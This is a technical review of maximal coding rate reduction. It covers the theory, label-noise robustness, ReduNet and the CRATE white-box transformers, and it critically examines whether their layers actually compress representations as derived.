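The first conclusion holds because rotating one class's subspace relative to another's can change the total rate R but not the rate of either class, so R_c stays the same. R is highest when the subspaces are perpendicular, because any overlap reduces the volume that the classes fill together. Rotating overlapping classes apart therefore raises ΔR whenever there is room to separate them.

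The second conclusion needs a stricter condition than the one in the 2020 paper. With d = 4, two equal classes, up to two dimensions for each and ε² = 1, both conditions hold, but one dimension per class gives a ΔR of 0.424 bits and two give 0.415. At ε² = 0.5, two dimensions per class give the higher ΔR, as the table shows, and in general the conclusion is correct once ε is small enough. The proof has a sign error in the step meant to rule out unused dimensions, but this doesn't affect the argument for perpendicular classes.

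In calculations by Yu and colleagues on artificial data, ten perpendicular classes in a 128-dimensional space had a ΔR of 20.7 when each class had one dimension and 116.6 when each had twelve (in nats, which are 1.44 bits each). In separate runs with overlapping subspaces, ΔR peaked at about 81 with 30 dimensions per class and fell to 70 with 50. So when classes have to share directions, more variety within each class raises the score only up to a point.

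Few other objectives reward this variety. An earlier method, orthogonal low-rank embedding, also pushes classes into perpendicular subspaces, but its score reaches its maximum of zero whenever the subspaces are perpendicular, regardless of how many dimensions each has. According to Yu and colleagues, it typically produces a one-dimensional subspace for each class.

The theorem takes the limit d_j on each class's number of dimensions as an input, so it doesn't determine how many dimensions a class should have. Each d_j is meant to represent how many independent ways the pictures of a class can vary, and nobody knows that number for photographs of cats.

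### Can training find it?

A description of the best arrangement is of little practical use if training gets stuck at a poor one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, studied this for a slightly different objective. They removed the limits on dimension and replaced the fixed feature length with a penalty:

F = R − R_c − (λ/2)‖Z‖²,

where ‖Z‖² is the sum of all the squared features. The strength λ must be positive and below a limit, which for k equal classes is (d/mε²)(√k − 1)/(√k + 1).

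They found that every critical point of F, meaning every arrangement of features at which its gradient is zero, is either a local maximum or a strict saddle, from which F curves upwards in at least one direction. Earlier mathematical work had shown that gradient ascent from a random start almost never ends at a strict saddle, so on this objective it converges to a local maximum. At every local maximum, the class subspaces are perpendicular, and the features of each class are spread equally over the dimensions of its subspace.

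The local maxima can still differ greatly in quality, because a class may have few or no dimensions at a local maximum. For very small features, R and R_c grow equally fast and cancel, leaving only the penalty, so even setting every feature to zero is a local maximum. With the fixed feature lengths of the original problem, a class cannot vanish, although it can shrink to one dimension. Global maxima use as many dimensions in total as the space and the number of pictures allow, but when classes differ in size, the smallest classes get dimensions first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the largest classes may collapse to zero.

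In one of their experiments, they optimised the features of four artificial classes with 30, 70, 40 and 60 members in a 100-dimensional space. Gradient ascent reached a local maximum that gave the classes 24, 23, 27 and 26 dimensions respectively. By their theorem, the global maximum would give them 30, 0, 40 and 30, leaving none for the largest class. The local maximum is plainly the more useful representation here, so a higher score does not always mean better features.

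A second paper from October 2026, *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), deals with how fast gradient ascent converges. It proves that close to the local maxima, the distance to the nearest one is at most a constant times the size of the gradient, so the surface has no long, nearly flat stretches there to slow gradient ascent. Convergence is therefore linear, meaning each step shrinks the remaining gap in F to at most a fixed fraction of its previous size. If that fraction were 0.9, for example, 44 steps would reduce the gap to about 1% of its original size.

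This rate applies only once the features are close to a maximum, and the paper gives no upper bound on how long that takes. In its experiments with neural networks, the fast phase began after about 1,000 steps on MNIST and 1,600 on CIFAR-10.

### From free features to a network

Both landscape papers treat the feature vectors as free variables, as if an optimiser could move the features of each picture separately. A real network can move them only by changing weights that all the pictures share. In the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues justify the simplification by the great flexibility of modern networks. The 2026 paper is more cautious and states that the result about speed does not automatically carry over to the weights. It does carry over if small changes in the weights can move every feature of every training picture independently, and by enough. This requires at least as many weights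 as there are features in the whole training set, or 6.4 million for 50,000 pictures with 128 features each, but having that many does not guarantee that the condition holds.

Small experiments suggest that the free-variable picture can be accurate for flexible networks. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on balanced subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, F reached 215.61, which matches the theoretical maximum to two decimal places, and the class subspaces were almost exactly perpendicular. These results cover only the training images, so they don't show whether the features would suit new ones.

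The 2026 paper does measure usefulness. Wang and colleagues trained on MNIST with three common optimisers, and at intervals they fitted a linear classifier to the features and checked its accuracy on test pictures. Before training, ΔR was 0.0009 and the accuracy was already 84.85%. After 1,000 steps, the optimiser with the highest ΔR (13.26) also had the highest accuracy (98.65%). But at step 600, the run with the highest ΔR had the lowest accuracy (96.10%, against 98.30% for the best). Over training as a whole, a higher ΔR went with better features, but it did not rank the runs reliably.

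The theorems also cover only the examples used in the optimisation. For data from a new source, researchers may add other terms to the objective. For example, Atghaei and Rahmati combine rate reduction with a classification loss and a term that keeps features consistent (*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, 2026).

Free features also create a problem with the labels, because the theorem of Yu and colleagues holds for any division of the pictures into classes. Randomly shuffling the labels of CIFAR-10 would not change the highest possible ΔR, and at the maximum each random mixture of cats, ships and aeroplanes would occupy its own perpendicular subspace. Yu and colleagues criticise cross-entropy partly because networks trained on it can fit random labels, but their theorem does not rule out a sufficiently flexible network doing the same under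 MCR².

### Training with wrong labels

In practice, MCR² was much more robust to wrong labels than this argument suggests. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They changed its last part to output 128 features, set ε² to 0.5 and computed ΔR on batches of 1,000 pictures. MCR² training produces features but no classifier, so they added one afterwards. For each class, they defined a subspace using the average feature vector and the 30 directions in which the features varied most. They assigned each test picture to the class whose subspace was closest to its features.

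With correct labels, this method reached 92.20% accuracy on test pictures. The features also had roughly the predicted shape. Features of different classes were almost perpendicular, and each class occupied about a dozen dimensions, so that together they occupied nearly 120 of the 128. The features of a network trained with cross-entropy occupied only slightly more than ten dimensions in total, which is consistent with neural collapse, the tendency of each class to shrink towards a single point. Within a class such as birds or ships, pictures whose MCR² features lay along the same principal direction were similar in shape, texture and style.

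Yu and colleagues then corrupted a fraction of the training labels at random and measured accuracy again:

| Share of labels corrupted | Cross-entropy | MCR² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.91% | 91.16% |
| 20% | 86.12% | 89.70% |
| 30% | 79.15% | 88.18% |
| 40% | 72.45% | 86.66% |
| 50% | 60.37% | 84.30% |

Even when half the labels are corrupt, the pictures labelled "cat" include far more cats than pictures from any other class, because the mislabelled ones are spread across nine other classes. A method can still find the right classes if it learns what most of the pictures with the same label have in common and does not memorise the exceptions. The results suggest that MCR² memorised fewer of these exceptions.

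The advantage with half the labels corrupted didn't depend on fine details of the method. Accuracy stayed between 83.7% and 84.5% when Yu and colleagues changed ε² to 0.75 or 1, or used between 10 and 50 directions per class in the classifier.

Some of the gap of 24 percentage points between MCR² and cross-entropy may come from the training settings. Yu and colleagues write that they used exactly the same training parameters for both methods, but their appendix lists different schedules and learning rates (0.1 for cross-entropy and 0.01 for MCR²). *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that the best learning rate falls as label noise rises, and that larger batches reduce the harm from noise. MCR² is also sensitive to these settings. With correct labels, halving the batch size to 500 lowered its accuracy to 82.33%, and a learning rate of 0.05 lowered it to 86.02%. A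 fair test would tune the learning rate and batch size separately for each method at every noise level.

### Why might it resist wrong labels?

Yu and colleagues suggest that MCR² compresses only the correctly labelled pictures. As evidence, they report that the total rate R converged to the same value at every level of label corruption, while the class rates were "inversely proportional" to that level. But if mislabelled pictures remained uncompressed, each labelled class would spread over more directions, and its rate should rise with corruption. Either the wording is a mistake or the measurement is evidence against their suggestion. *ReduNet* (2021), a longer paper on the same principle, repeats the wording. Comparing the features of correctly and wrongly labelled training pictures would test the idea directly. Yu and colleagues say that the reason for the robustness to wrong labels remains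 an open question.

Later papers have offered partial answers. *ERASE* (2023), which applies rate reduction to data arranged in networks of linked items, observes that R does not use the labels, so wrong labels can affect only the class term R_c. It models a wrong label as a shift in the features and argues that R_c remains accurate if the shift is no larger than the coding error. This condition seems too strict to explain the CIFAR-10 result. Moving a feature vector of length one into a perpendicular subspace shifts it by a squared distance of 2, four times the permitted squared error of 0.5. The observation about R does not fully explain the result either, since a flexible network could still lower R_c by fitting the wrong labels.

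The closest thing to a proof concerns a different method, contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by giving similar features to altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman prove that the resulting features vary mainly along one strong direction for each subclass in the data, and that these directions agree closely with the correct labels. A classifier that relies on these directions then has difficulty fitting the wrong labels. The proof does not cover the test by Yu and colleagues, because the corrupted labels in that test influenced the features.

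The robustness has some independent support. *Semantic Communications for Image Recovery and Classification* (2023) trained networks to send image features over a communication channel and to classify the images. MCR² again did better than cross-entropy when labels were wrong, especially when many of them were. Like Yu and colleagues, the paper attributes this to MCR² relying more on the structure of the data and less on the labels, but the accuracy comparison does not isolate the cause. *Efficient Maximal Coding Rate Reduction by Variational Forms* (2022) also lists robustness to wrong labels as a notable advantage over cross-entropy, citing the original result. It adds that MCR² can require a lot of computation, because each training step needs a determinant for every class and one for the whole batch.

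The robustness most plausibly comes from the network and its training schedule rather than from the objective. It is easier to train a network to give similar features to pictures that look alike than to give one mislabelled ship the features of a cat. If training stops before the network has learned such exceptions, the features mostly reflect the correct classes. This would reconcile the experiments with the theorem, but it would also mean that a larger network or longer training could weaken the robustness.

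### Grouping pictures without labels

Yu and colleagues also used rate reduction without labels. They made 50 altered copies of each picture by cropping, flipping and changing colours, and treated each picture's copies as a separate class. Each batch contained 1,000 copies, made from 20 pictures. After training, a standard clustering algorithm sorted the features of the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten groups. Yu and colleagues matched these groups to the ten true classes in the way that gave the highest agreement, then calculated the share of pictures whose group matched their class.

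Maximising ΔR in its original form gave a clustering accuracy of 0.570. The total rate R rose quickly at the start of training, and the objective then levelled off at what Yu and colleagues took to be a local maximum. They therefore replaced R with

R̃ = (1/2γ₁) log₂ det(I + γ₂(d/mε²) ZZᵀ)

and set both γ₁ and γ₂ to 20, the number of pictures in a batch. Dividing by γ₁ weakens the pressure to expand, so the features of each picture's copies first drew together and the whole set expanded later. The accuracy rose to 0.684, compared with 0.623 for the best earlier method in their comparison and 0.229 for simple clustering of the raw pixels. On two other collections, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, the lead over the best earlier method was much smaller: 0.347 against 0.327, and 0.491 against 0.482.

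The better result therefore came from a modified objective that is no longer a difference between two coding rates, and the optimality theorem does not apply to it. Even for plain ΔR, the theorem does not explain why the features should group by species or type of vehicle. Every picture counts as a separate class here, so maximizing ΔR would put the features of two cat pictures in the same batch at right angles, just like those of a cat and a ship. The grouping must again come partly from the network, which gives similar pictures similar features, and partly from training that stops short of the maximum. Yu and colleagues call these features far from optimal and list why they work for clustering as another open question.

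## Can the layers of a network be derived from the coding rate?

In the experiments with wrong labels, ΔR was only the training objective for ResNet-18, a network designed by trial and error. *ReduNet* aims to derive the network itself from the objective. For one kind of network, the derivation gives the value of every weight, but the resulting network takes a lot of computation and has only been shown to work on small problems. For transformers, the coding rate yields the general form of a layer after several substitutions, and the weights have to be learned by ordinary training.

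### Turning an algorithm into a network

Unrolling turns each step of an algorithm into a network layer. It suits gradient ascent, where every step takes the current features and returns slightly better ones. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun used unrolling in 2010 for sparse coding, which represents data by vectors with few non-zero entries.

For a training picture of class j with feature vector z, the direction that raises ΔR fastest is

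E z − (m_j/m) C_j z,

where

E = α(I + αZZᵀ)⁻¹ and C_j = α_j(I + α_jZ_jZ_jᵀ)⁻¹,

with α = d/(mε²) and α_j = d/(m_jε²). The first term comes from the total rate R and the second from the class rate R_c. Both E and C_j are tables of d × d numbers, so a layer can apply them just as it would apply ordinary weights.

*ReduNet* calls E the expansion operator. It multiplies each principal axis of the features by a factor that is largest where the features spread least, so adding Ez pushes the features toward those directions. The compression operator, C_j, does the same for the principal axes of class j alone. Subtracting C_jz mainly removes the parts of z that lie outside the directions in which the class normally spreads. Along an axis that E and C_j share, the combined step strengthens that direction in pictures of class j if the mean square of the class along it exceeds that of all pictures,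 and weakens it otherwise.

In the earlier example, where cats and dogs point 60 degrees apart, one step of size 1/α, followed by rescaling to length one, widens the angle to 71 degrees and raises ΔR from 0.34 to 0.39 bits.

### A new picture has no label

The formula needs to know the class of z, which for a new picture is exactly what the network should find out. The layer therefore estimates it. C_j shrinks vectors in the subspace of class j much more than vectors perpendicular to it (five times as much in the example), so the length of C_jz measures how badly z fits the class. The layer gives class j the weight

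π_j = exp(−s‖C_jz‖) / Σ_i exp(−s‖C_iz‖),

where s controls how sharply it prefers the best fit. It then computes

z + η(E z − Σ_j (m_j/m) π_j C_j z)

and rescales the result to length one. The weights π_j supply the layer's main nonlinearity. The construction uses these estimates even for the training pictures, whose classes it knows, so the step only approximates the true gradient. The approximation is likely to be poor in early layers, where the classes still overlap.

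Like a ResNet layer, the resulting layer adds a correction to its input, and its parallel operators C_j resemble the parallel branches that designers later added to ResNets. ReLU can replace the softmax only under the stronger assumptions that all features are non-negative and that the projection of z onto its own class is large and positive while its projections onto other classes are small or negative.

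The first layer computes E and every C_j from the training pictures and applies the step to each picture. The resulting features determine E and every C_j for the second layer, and so on. This procedure replaces the usual training by backpropagation, which passes the gradient of the loss backwards through the network to adjust the weights.

### Where convolution comes from

Most image networks before transformers used convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position in the picture. Designers chose them because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. In ReduNet, convolution follows from the objective if each class includes every shifted copy of its pictures, with pixels shifted off one edge reappearing at the opposite edge.

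For a row of pixels, the shifted copies form a matrix in which each column is the previous one moved down by one place. Such matrices are called circulant, and they stay circulant under addition, multiplication and inversion. E and C_j are produced by these operations, so they are circulant too. Multiplying by a circulant matrix amounts to sliding one filter along the row. The shifted copies of the next layer's features also form a circulant matrix, and the same argument works for two-dimensional pictures.

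All the shifted copies of a single picture usually span the whole space, which leaves no separate subspaces for the classes. *ReduNet* therefore first passes the input through several filters, which are random in its experiments, and sets weak or negative responses to zero. This helps if each class consists of sparse combinations of its own small set of motifs, an assumption about the data that does not follow from the gradient of ΔR.

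The circulant structure makes the matrices much faster to invert. Inverting them directly for n positions and C filters takes on the order of n³C³ operations. A Fourier transform splits the problem into n separate inversions of C × C matrices, which take about nC³ operations in total. With 200 positions, the inversions take about 40,000 times fewer operations.

### How well ReduNet works

The experiments in *ReduNet* were small. A 25-layer network built from 100 MNIST digits mapped the digits and their shifted copies into ten nearly perpendicular subspaces, and ΔR rose from layer to layer. *ReduNet* also measures accuracy with a 30-layer network, and compares the network as constructed with versions that were given an extra output layer and trained further on cross-entropy.

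| Starting weights | Backpropagation | Accuracy on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from 500 digits | No | 89.8% |
| Random | Yes, on all training digits | 93.2% |
| Computed from 500 digits | Yes, on all training digits | 97.8% |

The first two rows can't be compared fairly because the constructed network used only 50 examples of each digit. The last two can, and they show that the computed weights were a better starting point than random ones. After backpropagation, however, some layers may no longer raise ΔR.

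Building a layer for ten classes takes eleven matrix inversions, one for each class and one for all the classes together. Plain gradient ascent can also converge slowly, which leads to networks with hundreds of layers. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in a longer version of the CRATE paper discussed next, subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, acknowledge that direct implementations of ReduNet had not been competitive on real tasks at scale.

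### From classes of pictures to subspaces of tokens

CRATE (coding rate transformer) still treats each layer as one optimisation step, but learns the weights by backpropagation. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) applies the coding rate to the tokens of a single input. An image cut into N patches gives a matrix Z with N columns of d features each. Tokens have no class labels, so K learned subspaces replace the classes. Each subspace has p dimensions, and its axes are the columns of a d × p matrix U_k, so U_kᵀZ contains the coordinates of all the tokens in subspace k.

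The rate of the parts is now

R_c(Z; U) = Σ_k ½ log det(I + cA_k), with A_k = (U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ) and c = p/(Nε²).

In MCR² each class codes only its own members, but here every subspace codes every token. The full objective, the sparse rate reduction, is

R(Z) − R_c(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where ‖Z‖₀ counts the entries of Z that are not zero. The last term settles something the rates leave open. Rotating all the features together, along with the subspaces, changes neither rate, but it does change the number of non-zero entries. That number is low when the subspaces line up with the coordinate axes, so that each token needs only a few features.

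A CRATE layer works on this objective in two halves. The first lowers R_c, and the second deals with the other two terms.

### How compression turns into attention

The gradient of R_c is

c Σ_k U_kU_kᵀZ(I + cA_k)⁻¹.

A_k has one entry for every pair of tokens, which measures how similar the two are within subspace k. Self-attention also starts from scores between tokens. A standard attention head computes these scores from queries and keys and uses them to average the values, with a separate learned transformation producing each of the three. In the gradient of R_c, the single matrix U_k takes the place of all three transformations, and each subspace corresponds to one head.

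Getting from this gradient to the attention layer that CRATE uses takes five changes:

1. The first two terms of a series, I − cA_k, replace the inverse. This is accurate only if the eigenvalues of cA_k are well below 1. For an eigenvalue of 0.1, the exact factor is 0.91 and the replacement gives 0.90. For an eigenvalue of 3, the exact factor is 0.25 and the replacement gives −2, which reverses the direction of the step.
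2. A softmax of A_k replaces A_k itself, so that each token draws mainly on tokens from its own subspace. The softmax makes all scores positive. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and even a token that points the opposite way contributes with a positive weight.
3. The sum Σ_k U_kU_kᵀZ becomes simply Z. The two are equal if the subspaces are perpendicular and together contain all the tokens.
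4. The first three changes give a step of the form (1 − κc)Z plus an attention term, where κ is the step size. CRATE drops the factor 1 − κc and adds the attention term to the whole of Z.
5. A freely learned matrix W replaces c[U_1, …, U_K], the matrix that should carry the outputs of the heads back into the feature space.

The condition in the first item is hard to meet. If all N tokens have length one and lie in subspace k, the largest eigenvalue of cA_k is at least 1/ε², which is above 1 for any ε below 1. The replacement becomes worse the more successfully a layer gathers tokens into one subspace.

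The learned matrix W matters most in practice. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues introduce it "for the sake of implementation simplicity", but when they restored the derived matrix, accuracy on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) fell from 70.8% to 63.3%. A layer with a learned W may move the tokens in a direction that has little to do with the gradient of R_c, and later measurements found that the attention step can raise the rate. The published code also uses ordinary weight matrices for the U_k and does not constrain their columns to be perpendicular.

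Yu, Buchanan and colleagues give a second way to derive attention, based on removing noise. Suppose a token comes from one of K subspaces and has Gaussian noise added. If the noise is small and the subspaces satisfy a balance condition, the best estimate of the clean token is roughly a weighted sum of the noisy token's projections onto the subspaces. The weights are a softmax of the projections' squared lengths, so the subspace that fits best gets the most weight.

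The formula looks like attention, but its softmax weights subspaces, while the softmax in CRATE weights tokens. With only one token, CRATE's attention adds up all the projections with equal weight. This difference seems significant because weighting the subspaces is what removes the noise, although the paper describes the difference as minor.

### The sparsifying half

After compression, the layer should make the tokens sparser and raise R. The gradient of R contains the kind of matrix inverse that made ReduNet require so much computation, so CRATE avoids it. CRATE instead uses a learned d × d matrix D, called a dictionary, whose columns are assumed to be nearly perpendicular. The goal is to find sparse features Z′ such that DZ′ reproduces the compressed tokens Z. Multiplying by D then acts almost like a rotation, and rotations leave R unchanged, so the expansion term drops out of the calculation.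 This half of the layer is meant to preserve R, and no part of a CRATE layer is designed to increase it.

Three further changes make the problem easier to solve. The sum of the absolute values replaces the count of non-zero entries, a penalty on the squared error replaces the exact equation, and all entries have to be non-negative. CRATE then takes one step of the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), a standard method for such problems:

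Z′ = ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ).

This step replaces the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. With the default setting of η = λ = 0.1 and an exactly orthogonal D, the step mixes 90% of the old features with 10% of the rotated ones, subtracts 0.01 from every entry and sets negative results to zero.

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues concede that this choice has no rigorous justification. Their appendix gives a more careful derivation that keeps R in the calculation and reaches a similar formula, without the term that carries the old features forward. The derivation assumes that the tokens all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Such tokens already have the highest R possible for their length, so the expansion term cannot increase it further. A network with this version of the step reached 68.6% on ImageNet, compared with 70.8% for the simpler version.

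### CRATE beside a vision transformer

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues trained CRATE and standard vision transformers (ViT) on ImageNet with the same settings, then adapted them to smaller image datasets. The loss was ordinary cross-entropy, so sparse rate reduction shaped the layers but was not itself a training objective. The table gives the number of weights and the percentage of test images classified correctly.

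| | CRATE-Tiny | ViT-Tiny | CRATE-Base | ViT-Small | CRATE-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 6.1 | 5.7 | 22.8 | 22.1 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 72.4 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.9 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Oxford Flowers | 84.6 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 81.4 | 88.5 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 87.4 |

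With about 22 million weights, CRATE was 1.6 percentage points behind on ImageNet and nearly level on three of the four smaller datasets, a respectable result for a design with so few free choices. Changing most settings hardly affected accuracy, although making the sparsifying step five times larger lowered ImageNet accuracy to 66.7%. But the gap was wider among the smallest models, and adding weights improved accuracy little. CRATE-Large did slightly worse on ImageNet than ViT-Tiny, which has less than a tenth as many weights.

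The comparison also favors CRATE, because the training was brief and used only random cropping and flipping to vary the pictures, and vision transformers can do much better than they did here. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares CRATE-Base's 70.8% with a published 84.0% for a base-size vision transformer, which is larger and was trained differently.

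### Successors

Yang and colleagues suspected that the sparsifying half was what kept CRATE from improving with size. Its dictionary has only an eighth as many weights as the block it replaces in a standard transformer. They made three changes and called the result CRATE-α:

- The dictionary has several times as many columns as there are features, and the layer finds the sparse codes in two steps from zero. This added 5.3 percentage points on ImageNet.
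- A second, independent dictionary converts the codes back into features, which added another 2.0 points.
- The layer adds the result to the old features instead of replacing them.

Together, the changes raised accuracy by about 8 points from 68.5% in networks that split images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the Base version of CRATE-α reached 83.2%, compared with 79.5% for the best earlier CRATE model. The Large version, first trained on the bigger ImageNet-21K dataset, reached 85.1%. An even larger model, trained on image-caption pairs, classified 72.3% of ImageNet images correctly without training on ImageNet's labels.

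CRATE can therefore scale, but the changes bring it closer to the standard transformer. If the new block took one step instead of two, it would multiply by a matrix, apply ReLU, multiply by a second matrix and add the result to the old features, which is what the standard block does with a particular choice of bias. The independent dictionary also makes the derivation less strict, because codes chosen to reproduce the tokens through one matrix generally will not reproduce them through another. The sparse vectors are now intermediate codes inside the block, so the features that reach the next layer need not be sparse. Yang and colleagues maintain that the design remains mathematically interpretable. The compression half and the substitutions behind it are unchanged.

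In their longer paper, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues also use CRATE to fill in hidden parts of pictures, learn image features without labels, and model language in the style of BERT and GPT-2. They derive a decoder, which turns features back into data, from the link between compression and removing noise.

Models that write text need a further modification, because the gradient of R_c at one token also depends on later tokens. The 2026 edition of the textbook by Buchanan and colleagues adds a derivation of a causal version without this dependence. It also applies the rate-based objective to training without labels, presenting it as a justification for contrastive learning and for DINO, a method that trains a network to give matching features to different views of a picture. This use of the coding rate as a measure of good features does not depend on the derivation of the layers, since a network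 of any design can learn from such an objective.

The gradient of R_c also points to a more efficient design. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the work. But the same gradient can be written as

c Σ_k U_k(I + cU_kᵀZZᵀU_k)⁻¹U_kᵀZ.

Here the matrix to invert is p × p regardless of the number of tokens, and computation time grows only linearly with that number. A layer of this kind would need neither the series nor the softmax, though it would look less like ordinary attention. Another possibility is an attention-only network, which would keep the compression step but drop the sparsifying step, the only part of the layer meant to stop the features from collapsing.

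### What "white-box" means

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues call a network white-box if the motivation and structure of each layer are well understood as an approximate step towards some objective. ReduNet meets a stricter standard, at least before any further training, because every number in its operators is a known function of the training features, so one can say where each weight came from and what it is for.

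CRATE's derivation gives only the form of the layer, and training on cross-entropy learns the values of U_k, D and W. Both CRATE papers describe such networks as "fully mathematically interpretable", which is a stronger claim than a derivation with so many substitutions can support. Other derivations are also available, and the longer paper notes that attention has several competing interpretations.

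Someone can know that a layer of a white-box network pulls tokens towards subspaces without knowing what any subspace represents, or why the network mistook a ship for an aeroplane. Yang and colleagues therefore treat semantic interpretability as separate from mathematical interpretability. As evidence of the semantic kind, they report that CRATE's features tend to outline the objects in a picture, even when the network was trained only to classify. Mathematical interpretability is useful mainly because it yields a testable prediction. If each layer works as designed, R_c should fall and the features should become sparser from one layer to the next, and anyone with the trained weights can measure whether this happens.

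## Do trained networks reduce the coding rate from layer to layer?

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, tested whether CRATE's layers work as designed. They found that the attention step, as derived, raises R_c, the rate it is meant to lower. Complete CRATE networks behave more as designed, but the evidence that ordinary networks behave this way is weak.

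### Why the attention step raises the rate

One eigenvalue is enough to see the problem. Within subspace k, the tokens spread along perpendicular axes. Let x be the eigenvalue of cA_k for one axis, which is larger the more the tokens spread along it. The axis contributes ½ log₂(1 + x) bits to R_c. A gradient step of size κ multiplies the tokens' coordinates along the axis by

1 − κc/(1 + x).

For a small step this factor is a little below 1, so the spread shrinks and the rate falls.

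CRATE's derivation replaces 1/(1 + x) with 1 − x, which turns the factor into 1 − κc + κcx. The −κc comes from the first-order term in the series for the logarithm, and the +κcx comes from the second-order term. The network that Yu, Buchanan and colleagues built leaves out −κc. The remaining factor, 1 + κcx, is greater than 1 for every positive x, so the step stretches the tokens along every axis and raises the rate.

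The table gives the axis's contribution to R_c in bits, before and after one step with c = 1 and κ = 0.1.

| | x = 0.5 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Exact gradient | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Both terms of the series | 0.27 | 1.21 |
| Second-order term only | 0.32 | 1.30 |

Restoring the missing term therefore repairs the step only when x is below 1.

### Twelve layers of attention

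Hu and colleagues checked the argument on 12 stacked, untrained attention steps, leaving out the sparsifying half of each layer. They started with 196 random Gaussian tokens of 384 features each. Every layer had six random subspaces of 64 dimensions, perpendicular to each other, and both c and the step size were 1. In every layer, the step raised R_c, measured on the same subspaces before and after. R_c also generally rose with depth.

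They repeated the test with other versions of the step. The exact gradient lowered R_c across the layers. The series with both terms raised it, and so did the second-order term alone, with or without the softmax.

The scale of the tokens probably explains much of this increase. If the starting features have a variance of 1, for example, the eigenvalues x in the first layer lie roughly between 36 and 484, far outside the range where the series is accurate. Each token is also so much more similar to itself than to any other token that the softmax gives it almost all the weight. The attention term then nearly equals the token, so adding it roughly doubles every feature, which raises the coding rate without changing how the tokens are arranged.

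Real CRATE networks include layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size before the next operation and so cancels uniform growth. Normalisation may even restore some of the missing shrinkage. After rescaling, the sum of a token and its attention term points in the same direction as their average, and averaging a token with similar ones tends to draw them together. The toy test shows that the step doesn't perform the descent it was derived to perform, but it doesn't settle whether a complete CRATE layer compresses.

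The flaw also limits how far later theory applies to CRATE. Wang and colleagues present their 2026 fast-convergence result as support for networks derived by unrolling, but their theorem assumes that every step raises the objective by at least a fixed multiple of the step's squared length. That isn't guaranteed in CRATE, because its attention step can raise the rate it is meant to lower.

### What happens in complete networks

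Hu and colleagues next trained four versions of CRATE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all with 12 layers, 384 features and layer normalisation. The versions differ in how they return the outputs of the attention heads to the features:

| Version | Output matrix and sign | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | Derived matrix, added | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| CRATE-N | Derived matrix, subtracted | 81.52 | 55.11 |
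| CRATE-T | Transpose of the derived matrix, added | 85.49 | 60.59 |
| CRATE | Learned matrix, added | 86.67 | 62.40 |

CRATE-C follows the published derivation. CRATE-N is the most faithful to the objective because it reverses the sign so that the step shrinks the tokens and lowers R_c. CRATE-T has no such justification.

To follow the objective through the layers, Hu and colleagues computed

λ‖Z‖₀ + R_c − R

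with λ = 0.1. This is the sparse rate reduction with its sign reversed, so the layers should lower it. In networks with random starting weights, it fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and rose over the last three. This happened in all four versions, even though some of their attention steps push R_c in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the ReLU in the sparsifying half also helps to compress the tokens.

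The measure got worse during training, rising at almost every layer, with exceptions only in the last few layers of CRATE-C. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the untrained networks compress too much and lose useful information, and that training recovers this information but worsens the score. On this reading, the architecture does much of the compressing by itself, and learning to classify partly undoes it.

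However, the formula weights sparsity so heavily that these curves may show little about the coding rates. With 196 tokens of 384 features, as in the toy test, a matrix has 75,264 entries. Reducing the share of non-zero entries from 50% to 40% would lower the measure by about 750, while doubling every feature value would change R_c by at most 384 bits. The curves may therefore mostly follow the number of zeros the ReLU produces. Plotting the three terms separately would show whether they do.

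### The account of CRATE's designers

In 2023, before Hu and colleagues published their criticism, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues plotted two of the terms separately. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured R_c after the attention half of each layer and the share of non-zero features after the sparsifying half. In trained networks of all sizes, both usually fell from layer to layer. The share of non-zero features rose at the last layer, which they attribute to the linear classifier that follows it. Networks with more layers tended to lower both terms more effectively. Untrained networks did not lower them effectively, and the decline across layers emerged with training.

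This result and the CIFAR results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups compared different things. Hu and colleagues report that training raises the whole measure at a given layer, while Yu, Buchanan and colleagues report that R_c falls from layer to layer in a trained network. Both can be true, since a curve can move up as a whole and still slope down. The results for untrained networks are harder to reconcile. Hu and colleagues included the total rate R and used smaller images, and either difference could matter.

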